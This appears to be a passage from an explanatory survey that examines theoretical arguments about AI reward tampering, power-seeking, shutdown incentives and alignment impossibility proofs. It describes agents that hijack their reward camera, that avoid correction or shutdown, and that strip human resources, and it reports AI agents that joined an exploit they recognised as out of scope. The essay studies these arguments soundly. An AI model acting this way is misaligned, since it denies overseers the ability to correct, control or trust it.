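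Laidlaw and colleagues tested this penalty in four realistic settings. The table gives median true returns, where higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

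In every test, optimizing the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and optimizing it with the penalty did better. The results also depend on which differences are penalized. Developers of language models usually penalize differences in the choice of actions. In the glucose simulator, a policy can give only slightly less insulin at each step and still leave patients far outside the healthy range, so Laidlaw and colleagues penalize differences in the states the agent reaches as well. The table shows results for the best of several penalty strengths, which a designer could not pick this way without measuring the true reward. In the language model test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward.

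Later papers build on this definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a policy optimal for its repaired proxy never does worse than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) objects that Laidlaw and colleagues' method optimizes one fixed proxy. Its own method trains the agent against all proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

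The theorem gives no guarantee for a policy that does something the base policy never does. Actions that the base policy takes very rarely are also a problem, because r is hard to estimate for them. Suppose a language model almost always gives one of two answers, worth 0 and 10, but once in 1,000 times gives a third answer worth −90. If a learned reward scores the three answers 0, 10 and 11, its average error over the model's answers is only about 0.1, but an agent that maximizes it always gives the third answer.

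The true correlation r here is 0.84, so the formula would set a large penalty on an answer this rare. But if a developer checks 100 of the model's answers, there is a 90% chance that the third answer is not among them. In that case, the learned reward looks perfect, the developer estimates r as 1, and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

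## Reward tampering and the premises it needs

The theorems about proxy rewards leave out the cameras, programs and people that compute the reward and deliver it to the agent. Most arguments that an agent would tamper with these are long chains of conditions, so a reader has to check each premise and work out which ones the conclusion needs.

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an idealized agent that learns its goal from what it observes. They argue that it can never distinguish a message about the world from what the message describes. If people send a large reward because they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this.

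### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen explains the argument with an example in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In the example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. Designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box rules out a flawed proxy, since its number measures exactly what people care about.

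The agent has to learn which actions raise its reward, and it can explain its past rewards in two ways. The reward could be the number on the box, which Cohen calls the distal model, or the number the camera sees, which is the proximal model. Nothing has ever blocked the camera, so the two numbers have always agreed and the agent's data favour neither model.

The agent can test the distal model by holding a piece of paper with the number 1 on it in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the reward is 1, the distal model is wrong. From then on, the agent does best by controlling the camera's input for as long as possible and stopping anyone who might interfere.

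Designers could try to train this away by holding up papers themselves and pressing a button to signal that those readings don't count. But a revised proximal model, in which the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, would still fit. Cohen thinks enough such complications might make the proximal model too implausible for the agent to consider, and he would like researchers to look into it.

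### Six assumptions

Cohen gives six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent. The table lists them in his order.

| | Assumption | Cohen's support for it | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as people do | Success in an unfamiliar video game requires guessing what earns points | A system that does one narrow task well without such reasoning |
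| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Normal progress in reinforcement learning probably leads to such agents | An agent that Cohen designed to violate this assumption |
| 3 | It doesn't start out finding the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one | An agent that already understands cameras and computers can represent both models cheaply | A chess program, for which "winning brings reward" is much simpler than any story about a computer on Earth |
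| 4 | Testing the models costs little | A brilliant agent can usually think of a cheap test | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| 5 | Some available course of action would give it control of its reward, and it finds one | The agent has a rich set of possible actions | An agent that can only show text to a person sealed in a room with it, and that cares about nothing after the person leaves |
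| 6 | It beats less capable opponents in any contest it can win | Cohen considers this fairly clear | An agent not much more capable than the people guarding the camera |

A small calculation shows how these assumptions depend on each other. Suppose the box shows 0.6 at every step while the agent does its job, and the agent cares about the next T steps. The paper test takes one step, in which the agent earns nothing. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then take control of the camera and get 1 at every later step. An agent that gives the proximal model probability p gains from the test exactly when

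p × 0.4 × (T − 1) > 0.6

With T = 1,001, the test is worthwhile if p is above 0.15%, but with T = 5, p has to be above 37.5%. If a chess program assigned the proximal model a probability of one in a billion, its horizon would have to be longer than 1.5 billion steps for the test to be worthwhile. The third and fourth assumptions are therefore matters of degree, and a long enough horizon can make the test worthwhile even when the proximal model is very implausible.

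Now suppose an attempt to take control succeeds with probability s, and people switch the agent off for good if it fails. The attempt yields an average reward of s per step, so the agent tries only if s is above 0.6. If s is lower, the agent keeps working even if it knows that its reward comes from the camera. It also has no reason to run the test, because the result couldn't change what it does. Cohen uses the first four assumptions to argue that the agent will run the test, and the last two to argue that the test leads to catastrophe. In this example, though, whether the agent runs the test already depends on the last two.

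Cohen agrees that an agent too weak to take over would have little to gain, since people would shut it down as soon as they noticed anything wrong. He thinks a strong enough agent would go to extremes because its objective doesn't penalize effort. If seizing more resources cut its chance of losing the signal from one in a million to one in ten million, it would seize them.

Each of his proposed remedies tries to break one of the links. A short-sighted agent that maximizes its reward over the next hour would gain little from a takeover that takes a year. Designers would still have to check how quickly the agent could break the clock that ends the hour, since doing so may be much easier than taking over the world. Cohen has also worked on a pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst prediction among the models that still fit its data reasonably well. Seizing the camera is a new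 kind of action, so at least one of those models should predict that it will go badly.

### Four agents and a delusion box

An older comparison varies the agent's goal and keeps the opportunity to tamper fixed. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) gives four idealized agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. The agents are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and that no real computer could run.

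The first is a reinforcement-learning agent, whose reward is part of what it observes. It can program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. If P is its probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P per step. If r is the average reward it could earn honestly in a world with the box, then leaving the box alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

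P > 1/(2 − r)

For r = 0.6, this is about 71%.

The second agent tries to reach a goal as soon as possible, but it judges success by its observations. Suppose reaching the goal would take ten steps, while three faked observations would look like success. Each extra step halves the value of success, so the agent uses the delusion box once it assigns a probability above 1 in 128 to the box existing. The third agent tries to predict its observations correctly, so it programs the box to produce an easily predicted sequence.

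The fourth agent wants to learn as much as possible about its environment. It has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. All four agents have the same opportunity and the same kind of intelligence, so whether an agent keeps using the box depends on whether a faked observation serves its purpose as well as a real one. Hibbard (2013) notes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that only the reinforcement-learning case closely matches the original wireheading experiment, in which rats pressed a bar to send current to their brains' reward centres. The other agents have no reward signal to stimulate.

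Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. Once the reinforcement-learning agent has set its reward to 1, it can't gain any more reward and can lose it only if its code is changed. In a special case they work out, the agent behaves exactly like one that aims only to survive. The case is narrow because the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always gets a reward of 0, and the delusion box leaves the agent's view of the real world intact. They call their results "statements" and "arguments" and don't generally claim to have proved theorems. Still, the result supports the last part of Cohen's story, in which the agent protects its reward signal.

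### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for agents that have no incentive to tamper. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes represent the agent's actions, its rewards and other relevant variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee the incentive, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

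In the main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The designers want diamonds in a goal area and no rocks, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives 1 for each rock there and −1 for each diamond. The agent can flip the sign of either number by standing on a certain tile. It can also walk past a user, who corrects both. The table assumes one diamond and two rocks, and shows the reward per step once each agent has finished pushing.

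| Agent | Behaviour | Reward under the final reward function | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward it will receive | Makes both numbers positive and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current reward function, and plans for how a change would affect its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current reward function, and ignores how a change would affect its later actions | Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

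The second agent judges the future by its current reward function, so it has no reason to inflate its reward. But it can predict that a corrected version of itself would throw out the rocks, so it avoids correction. The third agent plans as if it would always follow its current reward function, so it has no reason to seek or prevent a change to that function.

However, the third agent is inconsistent over time. It may push rocks into the goal area, meet the user and then push the same rocks out again. Unlike the second agent, it also won't protect its reward function from accidental damage. Everitt and colleagues leave designers to decide whether they care more about preventing accidents or about being able to correct the agent.

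The result for the third agent requires the reward function to be private, meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. If other parties could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force. Showing that preservation is the second agent's only motive requires one more premise, that changes to the reward function carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

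None of this solves the problem of Cohen's camera. An agent that holds up a piece of paper changes the input to its reward function, not the function itself. In a second grid, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its own lens, and a reward function that counts diamonds in the latest image will count those too. Everitt and colleagues suggest calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that remembers taping a picture to its lens doesn't believe that a diamond is there. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

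Another of their designs, the "direct learning" agent, tries to satisfy the user's actual preferences rather than pursue the signal, and treats what the user says and does as evidence about those preferences. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a similar version of the MDP, in which a hidden parameter fixes what is valuable and reward signals are only observations. For such an agent, the number on the paper is worthless because the agent wrote it. Cohen's agent treats the same test as decisive because it pursues the number that arrives, whatever that number depends on. Cohen's argument needs this premise, although he doesn't list it as a separate assumption.

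Direct learning has drawbacks too. The agent never observes the user's true preferences, so designers have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to those preferences. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It might also interrogate the user by force to learn more.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

All of these agents have goals because a theorist wrote them into the agents' definitions, which is not how a trained network gets a goal. Turner's doubts about his power-seeking theorems came mainly from his view that training may not produce an agent that pursues reward. He argued for this view in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, posted under the name TurnTrout.

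His example is a robot that gets reward when a person presses a button after it puts trash in a bin. The robot has been making decisions about trash when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens its tendency to notice trash, pick it up and throw it away. Later the robot discovers it could press the button itself. Doing so would reinforce button-pressing and weaken its concern with trash, so a robot that cares about putting trash away has reason not to press it.

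Turner argued that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for whatever gets the most reward. For example, the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. He also pointed out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a network directly towards actions that earned reward, without using a model of the world to plan. He accepted that AIXI would seize its reward, but doubted that training real systems would ever produce anything like it. He therefore did not dispute Ring and Orseau's conclusions, but denied that they apply to trained networks.

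In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replies that an agent facing one new video game after another has to learn what counts as success as it plays. It must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. This is a good reason to expect advanced agents to watch the score closely, but a weaker reason to expect them to tamper with it. A player who wants to win also watches the score, but gains nothing from changing the number on the screen.

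Cohen also replies to this, saying that "it just wants to win at chess" and "it is convinced that reward comes only from winning at chess" describe the same agent. In his terms, the third assumption fails for Turner's robot because it is so biased towards the distal model that it never takes the proximal one seriously. They therefore disagree mainly about how easily training produces such a bias. Cohen thinks the bias would have to be enormous in an agent that acts generally in the world, while Turner thinks ordinary training tends to produce it by reinforcing decisions about the task before the agent has any thoughts about reward.

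Cohen considers evolution a poor guide because it is slow and can select only on what happens in real lives. People have not had time to evolve adaptations to sperm banks, for example, whereas a training algorithm with a world model could test a policy on imagined cases before they arise. Cohen's reply assumes training with a world model, which Turner's essay had set aside, so Cohen and Turner may each be right about a different kind of training.

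Turner acknowledges in a later post, written as TurnTrout, that language models have weakened his case. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning could strengthen. They may also learn the stereotype that clever AI systems seek reward, and then behave accordingly. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it by itself. He distinguishes it from specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of a task in an unintended way, for example by hard-coding the answers to a software test. He says the behavior observed so far is almost entirely specification gaming, and that deliberate changes to the reward function have been rare.

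### When tampering follows

An agent has reason to tamper with its reward signal if it chooses actions by the signal it expects to receive, looks far ahead, can work out where the signal comes from, and has a good enough chance of securing it. To apply this to a trained system, a researcher would first have to show that the system's goal is to receive such a signal. A model may receive no reward signal after training ends, so the researcher would also have to say which observation plays that role. Cohen suggests that for a chatbot it could be the user's praise.

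Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably prefers reward without the finished task to the finished task without reward, which can be tested. In his later post, he says he would accept as evidence a published result in which a system makes that choice more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that teach the system to maximize reward. A model's stated reasoning would be weaker evidence. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may want reward, but it may also be speaking loosely about doing well, repeating a phrase from its training data or seeking reward as a step towards some other goal.

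A system could fail this test and still take over its reward channel. Turner's 2022 essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want to control the button to prevent unwelcome changes to its values. The second agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid avoids the user for the same reason. A trash-collecting robot with this motive would have reason to stop people from using the button, but no reason to keep pressing it.

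## Testing whether a model assumes its conclusion

Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent uses the delusion box because they defined the agent to maximize a signal that the box can fake. Critics of such results complain that formal models of misalignment already contain, in their assumptions, the misbehaviour they are used to derive. In one sense this is true of every correct proof, because a valid conclusion never goes beyond its premises. People don't object to this in geometry, where they can accept Euclid's axioms and still find Pythagoras's theorem surprising.

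The complaint that a model assumes its conclusion is damaging when the premise the result depends on is as doubtful as the result and has no independent support. Suppose a theorist gives the coffee robot an extra unit of reward for disabling the person. The robot does so and the proof is correct, but anyone who doubted that robots would disable people has the same reason to doubt the extra reward. In Russell's version, the reward comes only from coffee, and the robot can't fetch coffee when it is off. A sceptic can accept both premises without already expecting the robot to disable anyone, and so can learn something from the proof.

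Most results are harder to sort than these two, because their conclusions come partly from the mathematics and partly from a number or definition the theorist chose.

### A universe of bits

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, had argued informally that agents with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this into a mathematical model and illustrated it with a "bit universe". Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means permanently disordered. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can use a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible at the end, and each region has a weight that sets how much a 1 there counts.

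Suppose there are two regions, one of them inhabited by people, and each region starts with five 1s and five 0s. If the human region has weight 1 and the other has weight 2, the agent does best to burn the human region's five 0s and use the energy to turn the other region's five 0s into 1s. This raises its utility from 15 to 25. If the human region has weight 3 instead, the agent does best to burn the other region's 0s and fill the human region with 1s, which raises its utility from 25 to 40.

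*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes the model with a stricter rule that lets the agent burn only 1s. The table shows both versions.

| Weights (human, other) | Bits the agent can burn | Human region at the end | Other region at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0s and 1s | five 1s, five X's | ten 1s |
| 3 and 2 | 0s and 1s | ten 1s | five 1s, five X's |
| 1 and 2 | only 1s | five 0s, five X's | ten 1s |
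| 3 and 2 | only 1s | ten 1s | five 0s, five X's |

In every row, the agent changes the human region, though nobody wrote this interference into its goal, which depends only on the number of 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that, under their rules, an optimal agent that gives the human region any positive weight leaves at most one 0 there.

But the weights alone determine which region loses its resources. Thorstad points out that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the designers, who could give the human region a large weight. He thinks the model would then show an agent moving resources towards people, which would not be a catastrophe.

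Benson-Tilsen and Soares have a partial answer. They argue that even a heavily weighted region isn't safe, since the agent arranges it to suit its own goal. Suppose the people want their bits to alternate between 1 and 0. An agent that gives their region weight 1 burns all the 0s, and one that gives it weight 3 turns them all into 1s, so both destroy the pattern. But if the people simply like 1s, the agent with weight 3 doubles the number they have. Under the original rules, even the agent with weight 1 leaves them their five 1s.

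The harm therefore comes from a premise about how human preferences relate to the agent's. Benson-Tilsen and Soares state openly that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. They cite Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky for this premise rather than deriving it from the model. Complete independence is a strong assumption about a machine that people design for their own purposes. The claim that designers capture human preferences imperfectly would be easier to defend, but the amount of harm would then depend on how imperfectly they do so.

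The model does better against an argument by the physicist Frank Tipler, who held that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. In the model, abundant resources elsewhere don't protect a region. An agent that is indifferent to the region strips it whenever it gains more from the resources than it uses up in taking them. An agent that cares a little about the region does the same if it gains more elsewhere than it could lose in the region. For example, if the other region starts with ten 0s and has weight 3, and the human region has weight 1, the agent burns all ten human bits. Someone who agrees with Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. That seems unlikely, since Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land gets about ten million joules of sunlight a day.

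They also say that their theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the idea obvious. In *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'*, a reader who was surprised to see a proof reports becoming slightly more worried about extinction from AI. That response is sensible if the reader had suspected that the informal argument didn't hold together, but mistaken if the reader took the proof as evidence about the goals designers will choose.

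### From useful goals to catastrophe

Thorstad's broader complaint is that the theorems and the argument for existential risk are about different claims. Power can help agents with many goals without their pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for existential risk also requires that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Agents that want some power might not go that far, just as most people want some money but very few want to rule the world.

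In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the value of having something from the value of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one, since he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has reason not to gather resources first, because that would only delay the milk. The off-button model includes such a cost, which is why its agent sometimes leaves the button alone. A theorem that leaves out the costs of seeking power can show that power is useful without showing that any agent will seek it.

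Thorstad also objects that the models assume almost nothing about how designers choose an agent's goals, so they show at most what could happen if nobody used any judgement. Designers may find it hard to choose well, but he says this "must be argued for, not assumed".

Thorstad also raises an objection he calls the wise fool problem, which earlier writers had raised too. The agents in these arguments are clever enough to overpower humanity, but theorists model them with simple reward functions that leave no room for reasons against doing so. Philosophers have proposed many ways to resist terrible trade-offs, such as moral constraints, risk aversion and limits on how much utility any outcome can have, and he asks why a superintelligent agent couldn't use them. Designers could also have the agent estimate the probability that people would find an act morally acceptable, and ignore the act if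 that probability is too low.

Thorstad (2026) reports that GPT-4o, asked to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This is evidence that a model can recognise a moral reason, but weaker evidence that it would act on one. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a hacking incident in which AI agents recognised that an attack was unintended and took part anyway. One of them wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it shows that a system can state a reason to stop and still carry on.

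Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation are different, and asks theorists to argue that agents will lack the motivation. But unless something outside the model shows that training produces good motives, a model in which the agent behaves well because it has them assumes its conclusion, just as the coffee robot model does when it adds extra reward for disabling people.

### Dreamland and the counting of goals

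Thorstad tests the power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues by changing the environment while keeping the method of counting. The theorems may seem less open to the charge of assuming their conclusion, because they use no weights and the conclusion is about most reward functions. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep.

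In the earlier example, a patient agent could settle in Off, Desk, Window or Shelf, and it chose Off for a quarter of the arrangements of rewards. If nine Dreamland states replace Off, the agent has twelve places to settle. The best of them is a Dreamland state for three quarters of the arrangements, so by the same reasoning, most goals now lead to harmless confinement.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If defenders of the theorems accept the result, the danger is easily remedied by giving agents a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that sheep-counting states are much alike, they no longer treat all arrangements of rewards alike, so they can't conclude that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state among many.

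Defenders could also say that training gives agents goals about their work, so few agents would care which sheep they counted. This is probably true, but it relies on information about training, and anyone who has that information doesn't need to count arrangements. The theorem is correct about both environments, but the example shows that the count depends on how finely the theorist divides the outcomes, a choice that need not reflect anything in the world.

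Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* avoids this problem by counting goals differently. It represents goals as computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long and calls a kind of plan convergent if it seems best for at least 90% of them. The number of programs stays the same however finely a theorist divides the shutdown state. But Arbital relies on intuition to judge whether a plan meets the 90% threshold, and it's unclear why training would draw goals evenly from short programs.

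Thorstad's other objection is that permuting an agent's values shows little about that agent. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange those values, one of the crimes has the highest value. Yet this does not mean he is lucky to be someone who would help her, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous. For permutations to matter, he argues, the agent must have been able to end up with the permuted values quite easily. Whether it could have depends on how it learns, which the model does not include.

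One reply is that Thorstad draws on what he knows about himself, including how he grew up and how he has behaved so far. People have no such record for a new kind of system, and counting is one way to represent their ignorance. Tarsney argues along these lines that if most possible goals give an agent reason to seek power, and developers can't easily confirm that training has removed the tendency, they shouldn't be extremely confident before deployment that a new agent lacks it. He adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

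This reply supports caution when people know very little. It doesn't support a specific figure, since with Dreamland in place the same ignorance would give a 75% chance that the agent shuts itself away. Evidence about training should quickly replace the count as it comes in.

### What follows from thin premises

To avoid assuming the conclusion, a theorist can assume as little as possible about the agent's goals. Gallow tries to do this by supposing that the agent chooses rationally and that its desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. The draw favours no outcome over another, and how much the agent wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants another.

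For a single choice between two options, these premises imply nothing about which the agent will prefer. With three or more options, they imply a small bias towards options that leave less to chance. A gamble's value is an average of the agent's desires for several outcomes, so it is usually middling, while a sure outcome is more often the best or worst option. Suppose one option has a certain result, two others are each a fair coin toss between two results, and the agent's desires follow a bell curve. The certain option is best about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%.

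Gallow finds two further biases in sequences of choices, one towards preserving present desires and another towards acts that allow more choices later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the first, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. An agent that improves its own mind could even leave more to chance, because it may not know what its smarter self will choose.

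The results about single choices are unlikely to trouble believers in instrumental convergence, since the point of gathering resources is to use them in later choices. The bias towards having more choices is much closer to what they mean. But Gallow distinguishes it from a bias towards power, and anyone who wants to infer the second from the first has to say what the agent's environment is like. He concludes that the three biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

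A model can also assume its conclusion through its definition of power. Gallow points out that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. Birthday candles would also never be a disadvantage if having them required giving nothing up, but nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect them, so never being a disadvantage is not enough to predict that such machines will seek something.

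Turner noticed a related problem in his own early work. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a forum post from late 2019, he admitted that one link he had drawn between power and optimal behaviour was "a bit tautological". His theorem let one infer how often a set of paths is optimal from how much those paths contribute to a state's power. In the earlier example, the Room had power 3/4, and the Desk, the Window and the Shelf were each best a third of the time, so each contributed 1/4. But calculating the Desk's 1/4 requires already knowing that it is best a third of the time. The proof was correct, but nobody could use it to predict an agent's behaviour without already knowing that behaviour.

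Turner softened his claims and looked for a better theorem. The 2021 paper compares the sets of options available from different states, which a reader can check before knowing which option is best. This removes the circularity but leaves the questions about counting.

Tarsney tries to show that power can be a convergent goal without being one by definition. Like Gallow, he starts from random goals. He assumes that any reshuffling of the agent's utilities among outcomes is equally likely, that every range of utilities has a nonzero probability, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He measures power by the range of probabilities the agent can bring about, so the definition doesn't refer to what the agent wants.

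Suppose there are three possible outcomes. Without money, an agent can give any one of them a 50% chance and the others 25% each. With money, it can give any one of them 80% and the others 10% each. Every agent with a preference among the outcomes would rather have the money. For an agent that values the outcomes at 0, 0.5 and 1, the money raises expected utility from 0.625 to 0.85, so the agent would accept up to a 26% risk of the worst outcome to get the money.

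Tarsney grants that his results are elementary but argues that they are not empty, because they imply that agents may make sacrifices and take risks to gain power. This is a fair reply to Gallow. Still, the example's conclusion depends heavily on the premise that money helps equally with every goal, which Tarsney calls an idealization.

Tarsney's ranking often gives no answer when options involve trade-offs. For example, suppose there are four outcomes and an agent could be in one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any single outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In the second, it can give any single outcome a 50% chance and the rest one in six each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome does better in the first position, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that likes only one does better in the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2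 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position can predict what agents with random goals will tend to choose.

The difficulty largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal. Even then, power in Tarsney's sense need not harm anyone. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order without having taken it from the others. Tarsney expects power to be partly rivalrous when agents disagree and won't defer to each other, but he leaves this for others to investigate. He also says he has not argued that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

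### When the definition of "aligned" does the work

Some recent papers claim to prove that alignment is impossible, and the premise to examine in them is the definition of alignment or safety. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) calls a policy perfectly safe if it causes no harm on any possible input. A chatbot that would give a harmful answer to one prompt in a trillion fails this test, even if nobody ever types that prompt.

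Yao shows that safe policies have measure zero among all policies. Zador used nearly the same phrase in 2019 for scenarios in which killing people is the best plan. Whether a set is vanishingly small depends on what one measures. Suppose we place policies on a line from 0 to 1 according to how often they cause harm. The perfectly safe policies occupy a single point, which has no length, but those that cause harm less than 1% of the time occupy a hundredth of the line.

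Yao anticipates this objection and states that, under general conditions, the impossibility results carry over to small positive error rates. The measure result does not carry over on the line, so those conditions must exclude such cases, and a reader has to check whether real systems meet them. Yao argues separately that checking safety is coNP-complete, so no known method is efficient in every case, even when some error is allowed.

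The paper's central argument is easier to test. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a complex task. Yao claims that teaching a rule requires comprehensive examples, and that producing those examples requires a complete specification of the rule. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. But programs trained on a limited set of handwriting examples can read handwriting that wasn't in the set. This shows that the argument is weak against a standard that allows some mistakes, though it doesn't refute the claim about perfection, because the programs still make mistakes.

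Großmann is more careful about what such theorems establish. He cites a 2026 paper by Agarwal which shows that, for sufficiently general computer architectures, no procedure can decide in every case whether a system has a given alignment property. Großmann notes that this is a worst-case result and doesn't mean that every restricted system is hard to verify. Similarly, no program can decide for every program whether it will stop, but anyone can see that a program that only prints one word will stop. He also grants that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions.

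His claim that alignment is "not solvable" is therefore about a guarantee that holds across open-ended conditions. Someone who wants a system that behaves well enough in a known range of uses can accept the claim and keep working. But Großmann also gives an independent argument for a strict standard, which is that rare failures add up at large scale. If a system handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million, it fails a thousand times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether a failure is a wrong recipe or a cyberattack, and the proofs don't address how severe failures are.

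### Checking a premise

One can apply the test to a new result by replacing the premise an opponent would dispute with its opposite and leaving everything else unchanged. In the bit universe, that premise is that human preferences are independent of the agent's. If the agent instead wants exactly the pattern of bits that the people want, it still interferes, but the harm disappears. The harm therefore depends on the premise. That alone is not a fault, because proofs normally depend on their premises.

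A reader can next vary the premise by degrees, since the truth is often somewhere between it and its opposite. Suppose the agent has plenty of energy and wants a pattern that matches the one the people want in eight of their ten bits. If their region was random, about five bits were already right by chance, and the agent raises that to eight. If the people had already arranged all ten bits as they wanted, the agent spoils two. So an imperfect match can help or harm, depending on how many bits were right before. The two wrong bits could also matter more than the other eight, for instance if they represented the air supply.

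The next step is to look for evidence about the premise that doesn't rely on the conclusion. For the bit universe, this would be evidence of how closely the goals of trained systems match what their designers wanted, especially in situations the training didn't cover. The CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin provides a little such evidence, because its mismatch arose from ordinary training and nobody wrote it in. If a theorist can offer no such evidence for the disputed premise, the critics' charge is justified, regardless of the proof's length.

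## Proofs that safe behaviour is possible, and the symmetry argument

Theorists have also proved that an agent will accept shutdown under certain premises, and those premises need the same scrutiny. Stuart Russell co-wrote one of the best known of these proofs three years before he used the coffee robot in the Facebook argument.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering one action and has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

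Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the action being worth +6 or −4 to the person, and the person knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +6 | If the action is worth −4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Deferring is better than acting by 2, the average loss the person prevents, and better than switching off by 3, the average gain the person allows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that neither advantage can be negative if the person chooses rationally, and that both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot then has no reason to disable its switch, even if it is very confident in its plan. They compare this result to a standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

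The coffee robot has the opposite incentive because its person may switch it off regardless of what it is doing. If the person in the off-switch game also pressed the button at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 0.5 and the robot would do better to act. So the two results are compatible. The robot in the off-switch game defers because the person's decision is evidence about its goal, while the coffee robot already knows that its only goal is coffee.

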